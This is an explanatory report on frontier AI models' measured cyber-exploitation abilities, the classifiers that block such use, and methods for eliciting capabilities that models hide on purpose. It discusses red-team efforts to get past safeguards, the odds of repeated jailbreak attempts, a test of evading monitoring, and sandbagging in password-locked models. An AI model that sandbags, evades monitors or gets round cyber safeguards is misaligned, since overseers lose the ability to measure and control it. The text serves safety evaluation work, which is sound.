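The word "tasks" suggests that Anthropic left cyber exercises out of post-training, where a model attempts problems and earns rewards for solving them. It does not suggest that Anthropic removed writing about security from the pretraining data. Opus 5 learned partly from public websites, many of which discuss security, and Anthropic describes its data filtering only in general terms. These statements also do not define a cyber task, so repairing a memory error could count as one or as ordinary programming. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news summary from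 the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the number of parameters, the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Two of Anthropic's tests help separate finding a vulnerability from exploiting it. One, OSS-Fuzz, covers about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. The model gets an entry point into a fully patched program, with no hint about where a weakness might be. It earns a fifth of the marks for a crash caused by a memory error, more for each further degree of control over the program's memory, and full marks for controlling which instructions the program runs.

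The Firefox 147 test begins at a later stage. The model receives 50 groups of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in that version of the browser, and must turn one into an exploit that copies a secret to another directory. It gets half marks for controlling a processor register, which is a step towards a full exploit. Each model gets 250 trials. The test uses Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that surrounds it in the real browser, so a successful exploit would not be enough on its own to attack someone's computer.

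Anthropic ran both tests with safeguards off.

| Model | OSS-Fuzz: crash or better | OSS-Fuzz: full control | Firefox: register control or better | Firefox: working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | – | 0 targets | 35.2% | 1.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 54.5% | 0 targets | 13.2% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 0 targets | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 targets | 87.2% | 52.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 targets | 86.8% | 70.8% |
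| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 targets | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 targets | – | 98.0% |

The system cards contradict one another on Opus 4.8's OSS-Fuzz result. The Mythos 5 card reports that Opus 4.8 produced a crash or better on 61.5% of targets, but the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards give 61.5% as the share of targets on which it failed. The Mythos 5 version is more likely to be right, because Anthropic describes Sonnet 5, which scored 54.5%, as slightly less capable than Opus 4.8.

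On either reading, Opus 5 caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz counts of 4 and 13 are small enough that chance could explain part of the difference. The Firefox gap, 131 working exploits against 221, is far too large to be due to chance. The gap is widest at the last stage, completing an exploit after gaining control of a register. Of the trials in which a model got at least that far, Opus 4.8 completed an exploit in 13%, Opus 5 in 60%, Mythos Preview in 82% and Mythos 5 in 98%.

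Anthropic says Opus 5 became better at security because it became more capable in general. This is plausible for finding flaws, since debugging also requires reading code closely and noticing where it goes wrong. Turning a crash into control of a machine takes a chain of specialised steps that ordinary programming rarely requires, so it makes sense that this skill would lag without practice.

However, the evidence that Opus 5 has fully caught up at finding flaws is weaker than it looks. The three Mythos models and Opus 5 all scored between 76.7% and 80.0%, and Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 despite being better at exploits. OSS-Fuzz may no longer distinguish strong models at this stage. Anthropic also cites the half marks on the Firefox test as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities, but the test gave the model the crashes, so those marks measure the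 early part of exploitation.

The lag in exploitation is also shrinking. Opus 5's success rate on the Firefox test was nearly six times that of Opus 4.8, released two months earlier under the same stated policy. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 took full control in 99 of 410 runs, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8 and 132 for Mythos 5. Leaving cyber tasks out of training may have slowed the growth of this ability but did not stop it.

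### Attacks on simulated networks

Opus 5 also did worse than Mythos 5 at planning whole attacks in Anthropic's own tests. These used nine scenarios from CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular in which a model has to carry out an attack in several stages. Opus 5 succeeded 33.7% of the time, compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5 and 24.4% for Opus 4.8.

UK AISI got a different result when it tested early versions of both models on three simulated networks. In each network, the model starts with limited access and has to combine several weaknesses to reach a goal such as stealing data.

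| Simulated network | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", a company network | Completed in 8 of 10 attempts | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| "Doing Life", a similar network with basic defences | Reached step 22 of 23 | Reached step 21 of 23 |
| "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system | Not completed | Not completed |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. Opus 5 got further than any other model on "Doing Life", but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. On "Cooling Tower", which only Mythos Preview has ever completed, Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on average. UK AISI judged that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks from the inside.

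The lag may have disappeared because UK AISI built the networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker who is persistent and good at the command line can get far with such weaknesses, without inventing a new way to corrupt a browser's memory. The networks were small and had no active defenders, but the results show that a model can lag behind a stronger one at writing exploits and still be as useful for some kinds of attack.

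### The missing twin

The scores cannot show how much of the remaining lag comes from the missing training. Call the released model Opus 5, and imagine a twin that differs only in having also practised on cyber tasks. The gap to Mythos 5 then has two parts:

C(Mythos 5, B) − C(Opus 5, B) = [C(Mythos 5, B) − C(twin, B)] + [C(twin, B) − C(Opus 5, B)].

The second bracket is the effect of leaving out cyber training, and the first covers every other difference between the models, including size. Together they add up to 36 points on the Firefox test, but the cyber results Anthropic reports don't show how much each contributes.

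Judging by Mythos Preview, the first bracket could be large. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, also from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic didn't train that model on security tasks either, and its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Yet it produced working exploits in 70.8% of Firefox trials, 18 points more than Opus 5. If that account is right, two models without cyber training can differ that much for other reasons. The cyber chapter of the Mythos 5 card doesn't specify whether Mythos 5 had such training. If it didn't, comparing it with Opus 5 can't show the effect of leaving the training out.

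Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is also stronger than Opus 5 at long, autonomous biological research, and it does not attribute this to withheld training. The comparison is rough, but Opus 5 may simply be weaker at the longest and hardest tasks in any field, including cybersecurity.

Some evidence suggests that general programming skill doesn't fully explain why Opus 5's exploits were worse than those of Mythos 5. Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a coding test, and beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, another test of practical work. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so if programming skill alone determined the quality of exploits, Opus 5's should have been nearly as good. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, attributes part of the gap to the missing cyber training. That fits the evidence, but the effect can't be quantified.

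Scores from the earlier models are also inconclusive. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 73.8%. The drop could be a result of Anthropic's attempt to reduce cyber skills. But Opus 4.7 also lost more than four points on BrowseComp, a web search test, and Anthropic wasn't trying to reduce search skills. Sonnet 5 had a larger drop on CyberGym, from Sonnet 4.6's 65.2% to 52.7%, but it improved on OSS-Fuzz, ExploitBench and the Firefox test.

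Elicitation is a further uncertainty. Anthropic ran ExploitBench with the benchmark's standard harness and did not build one to improve the scores, so the results are lower bounds. A model that was never trained in exploitation might gain more from expert scaffolding than one that was. If so, a skilled attacker would be able to close part of the measured gap.

To properly measure the effect of leaving out cyber tasks, Anthropic would need to train a second version of the model with them included. If it left them out only after pretraining, it could reuse the same pretrained model and repeat only the later training, this time with the cyber tasks. It would then run both versions through the same tests with the same harnesses. *Deep Ignorance* measured its filter with the same kind of comparison.

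A test requiring less compute would be to fine-tune Opus 5 on a modest number of exploitation tasks, unlike those in the benchmarks, and see how far its scores rise. Any gain would be a lower bound on what full cyber training could add. A large gain from little training would also mean that leaving out cyber training offered little protection against anyone who could retrain the model. Anthropic has already used a similar test to measure how well Mythos 5 could evade monitoring. It fine-tuned the model on successful attempts or optimised its prompts, and performance approached what Mythos Preview had managed without such help. The cyber chapters of the cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 report neither a twin nor a fine-tuning test of this kind.

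Even a perfect twin experiment would answer only part of the safety question. A model that never trained on cyber tasks is close to the reference model in the definition of removal, and general training can make even a reference model dangerous. Opus 5 wrote working exploits in half of the Firefox trials, although Anthropic says it was never taught to.

### The filters Anthropic kept

Anthropic did not rely on leaving out cyber training to make these models safe to release. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both have classifiers that block prohibited uses and high-risk dual-use work. With the classifiers on, both models scored zero on the Firefox test, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.8's CyberGym score fell from 78.8% to 1.0%. Like Fable 5's ExploitBench result, these scores come from tests made up of open requests for attacks. Still, Anthropic has measured a large effect from the classifiers and has published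 no measured effect from leaving out the training.

Anthropic also sets the strength of the filters by what a model can do, regardless of what it was trained on. Sonnet 5 got safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on some tests, so Anthropic gave it safeguards resembling Fable 5's. When these safeguards block a request in Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to Opus 4.8.

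The main exception is that Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic later allowed for Fable 5.1 too. Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. They still block exploit writing, penetration testing and searches for flaws in compiled programs. The classifiers are therefore most permissive about finding vulnerabilities in source code, where Opus 5 appears to match Mythos 5, and strict about tasks where it lags. Anthropic argues that access to source code favours defenders. This holds for private software, but anyone can read the code of open-source projects like those in OSS-Fuzz.

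A weaker ability to write exploits matters most when someone gets past the filter or has permission to work without part of it. Anthropic lifts some blocks for customers in its Cyber Verification Program. Trajectory Labs, which spent about 100 hours attacking Opus 5's safeguards, completed one of the test tasks with a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely on others. Going by the Firefox figures, an attacker who got through would have a model that succeeds about half the time instead of nearly nine times in ten. But an attacker can try again, and if attempts were independent, three tries at 52.4% would produce at least one working exploit 89% of the time, about the same as a single try with Mythos 5. Repeated attempts often fail for the same reason, so the real figure is probably lower, but an attacker could still close part of the gap between the two models by running Opus 5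 a few more times.

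## How well elicitation finds a capability hidden on purpose

A tester who fails to get a capability out of a model learns little unless the same method works on models that have the capability. Ordinary models are a poor check on the method because nobody knows for certain what they can do. Researchers therefore train models to hide a known capability and see which methods recover it, much as a laboratory checks a drug test by adding a known amount of the drug to a sample.

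### Models with a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned language models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In simplified notation, the training data were

D = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x, strong answer)},

where x is a problem. The password shows what the model can really do. Testers then try to unlock the model without it, and measure their success by

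recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with password − locked score).

If recovery is far below 100%, the method has produced a false negative, meaning that it missed a capability the model has.

The experiment covered five tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering MMLU questions, explaining mistakes in code, and a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. The locked models for all but the toy task had about 7 billion parameters. Most of them imitated Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion parameters, and the MMLU model imitated a larger Pythia.

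Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance when the answers were long. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password.

Bad demonstrations were much less effective. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong, the models became better than Llama 7B but stayed below their real ability, however many answers they were trained on. This is a problem for testing dangerous capabilities, because testers may not have an expert who can write good answers, and the model may be better than any expert.

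Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade the model's own attempts, not demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining mistakes, but did badly in mathematics. The locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were hardly any correct solutions to reward. Reinforcement learning is therefore least reliable when the model hides its ability most thoroughly.

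These locks may also have been unusually easy to undo, because most came from a short fine-tuning run on a finished model. In the toy task, models that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a harder type that also used circuit breaking to scramble the model's activations when the password was missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in this comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden knowledge in multiple-choice tests, but activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, could not. In code generation, only fine-tuning worked.

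*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) later tested four of the same models, all based on Mistral, with less clear-cut results. The table shows the models' accuracy without the password. The paper's own method trains small adjustments to a few selected attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens.

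| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the reply | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
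| Adjusting selected heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

No method was best on all four models, so a tester who relied on one would have underestimated at least one model. Fine-tuning did worse than simple prompting on the locked models. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but Niyigaba and colleagues used very small training sets, with only four examples in their main comparison, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. The results also varied a lot between runs. In a related test with Qwen3-32B told to answer badly, full fine-tuning on four examples brought its MMLU score to 64% on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points over five runs.

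Le and colleagues showed that steering had failed because of how researchers applied it. If h is the model's activation vector and v is the direction that separates locked from unlocked behaviour, their method replaces h with

h − (h·v)v + t·v,

which sets the position along v to t, the value it has when the model is answering properly. Ordinary steering only pushes h some distance along v. In one model they examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way from its locked to its unlocked value, and then jumped. A push that stops short of the threshold looks like complete failure, even though a slightly larger one would unlock the model.

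With the right value of t, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, about as much as fine-tuning did. But Le and colleagues calculated v and t from examples of the model answering with the password, which a real tester wouldn't have. Without using the password, they recovered only about 28% on WMDP. A direction taken from a model instructed to answer badly also recovered almost nothing from a model trained to do so. Success against one way of hiding a capability therefore doesn't show that a method works against another.

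### Misses and false alarms

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that password-locked models are an easy test. A method that unlocks them may therefore still miss a capability that is harder to reach. The researchers built a model that hides software vulnerabilities it has found. Every prompting method they tried failed to reveal the vulnerabilities, as did brief retraining, but longer retraining succeeded.

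Their results also show that elicitation can reduce the capability it is meant to reveal. The original model, before the team hid anything, found 71% of the harder vulnerabilities. After the kinds of brief fine-tuning that the team used for elicitation, it found only 24% to 32%. A tester who saw only the lower scores might have concluded that the model had never been good at finding them.

Elicitation can also appear to recover a capability that the model doesn't have or can't use. Training may teach the model something new, and lenient scoring may count useless answers. On one of the circuit-broken models from *The Elicitation Game*, Le and colleagues seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance when they only checked which answer letter the model preferred. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35%. A tester who wants to know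 whether a model can explain something dangerous should therefore have it write an explanation.

In a UK AISI exercise described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that prompting and reading transcripts did not reliably detect hidden capabilities. Probes of the activations were more promising but easy to mislead. Training on correct answers worked best, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too.

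### A procedure for checking a removal claim

These experiments suggest how to test a developer's claim that a capability is gone.

1. State the claim and the attack budget before testing. The statement should name the system, the test, the margin ε allowed over the reference model, and every part of the budget. Otherwise the developer can dismiss any success afterwards as unrealistic.
2. Check the method on a model known to have the capability. The best choice is a copy of the original model in which someone has hidden the capability by a similar kind of change. The testers should also run the same training on the untouched original to see how much damage the training does.
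3. Fine-tune on related but separate data, as Deeb and Roger did with their split of facts. If the data are too remote from the test, the training may miss the capability, and Greenblatt and colleagues found that data from subjects outside the lock did little to undo it.
4. Plot the score against the amount of training, beside a reference model.
5. Test every product surface that runs on the same weights, and record the date of each test.

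Step 4 requires a plot because latent and absent capabilities respond differently as training data grows, according to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026). In the invented example below, two edited models and a reference model take a four-option test after training on different numbers of examples.

| Training examples | Model with suppressed capability | Model with removed capability | Reference model |
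|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| 10 | 48% | 27% | 26% |
| 100 | 58% | 34% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 49% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 64% | 64% |

The three models look the same before training and almost the same after 10,000 examples, so only the rows in between give the suppression away. If n(s) is the number of examples a model needs to reach score s, the useful figure is

n_reference(s) ÷ n_edited(s).

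At a score of 48%, the ratio is 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 for the suppressed model, so restoring the capability takes a hundredth of the data needed to teach it. For the removed model, the ratio is close to 1 at every score, as the definition of removal requires. Fine-tuning results vary a lot between runs, so testers should repeat each measurement several times and compare the best runs, giving every model the same number of tries.

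### What 2,000 failures show

Suppose testers make n attempts and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors use the same rule when an operation has not yet caused a particular complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for samples of more than 30.

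The private bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions. If that many attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15% per attempt. At that rate, someone who made another 2,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take about 3 million failures.

Even this bound assumes that the testers recognise every success. A medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the graders catch a share d of real successes, the bound rises to 3/(n·d). If they miss half, the bound from 2,000 recorded failures is 0.3% instead of 0.15%.

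The attempts also have to be independent. If the 2,000 submissions are 50 ideas with small changes in wording, and every version of an idea fails for the same reason, the effective n is closer to 50 and the bound is 6%.

Some requests are also much easier to get through than others, so an average success rate can be misleading. A request that succeeds 0.3% of the time has a 74% chance of failing in all of 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran automated attacks on two models with 159 harmful requests. Predicting what share of requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts from each request's success rate in its first 100 gave estimates that were 12 percentage points too low on average.

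They reduced the error to under 2 points by modelling how the success rates vary between requests. In their model, the share of requests that still resist after N attempts is approximately

resisting after N = resisting after n × (n/N)^α,

where the testers estimate α from the first n attempts. If α is 0.4 and 30% of requests still resist after 100 attempts, about 12% should resist after 1,000. But the formula needs some successes to estimate α, so it can't help when every attempt has failed.

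These calculations all assume that later attempts resemble earlier ones, so they don't cover an attacker who adapts. Someone who has failed 500 times may have learned which words set off the filter, and can use that knowledge on attempt 501. The success rate can also jump from almost zero to almost 100% once someone finds a universal jailbreak, even for people who only copy it. However many attempts fail, the 3/n rule bounds the success rate only for the kind of attempt the testers made, not for methods nobody has tried.

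When attackers adapt, reporting their effort is more informative than reporting their success rate. A developer could say, for example, that three specialists who were free to change their methods spent ten days without success, and that the same specialists broke a comparable system in two days. The second result shows that the team was capable of finding a weakness.

### The access verifiers need

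Outsiders can carry out only part of the procedure, depending on their access.

| Access | What it lets outsiders check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public products and the API | Whether prompts can bring out the capability on each surface | Whether a failure comes from a filter, a refusal or the weights |
| The API, with filters off and a version without refusal training | Whether those safeguards were blocking the capability | Whether the weights still hold knowledge that an edit has suppressed |
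| A fine-tuning service | How quickly the model relearns | Whether steering or other tampering would recover more |
| The weights, or controlled access to the model's internals | Steering, rounding or deleting weights, and customised training | Attacks that nobody has invented yet |

Outsiders with ordinary API access can disprove a claim that a capability was removed, but not confirm it. Their access is more useful if it includes log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible token. These can show that a model favours the right answer even when it writes something else. According to Charnock and colleagues, log-probabilities also give more accurate estimates than sampling answers alone, but can reveal details of the model's design.

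Outside testers can use a fine-tuning service to make the comparison in step 4 if the developer accepts their data without filtering it and also offers a reference model. Without a reference model, they have to use Deeb and Roger's method, which covers only isolated facts. OpenAI could train gpt-oss however it liked before releasing it, but outside testers of a closed model depend on what its developer allows, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes.

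Testers don't always need a copy of the weights to study a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting testers work through a restricted interface or on the developer's premises, so that the weights stay on the developer's servers. They also recommend that developers share information testers couldn't get by querying the model, such as the system prompt, how the safeguards work, and how much hazardous text got past the training data filters.

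Testers also need to know which version of the model they are testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change considerably over several weeks of testing, so the public may get a different version from the one the testers examined.
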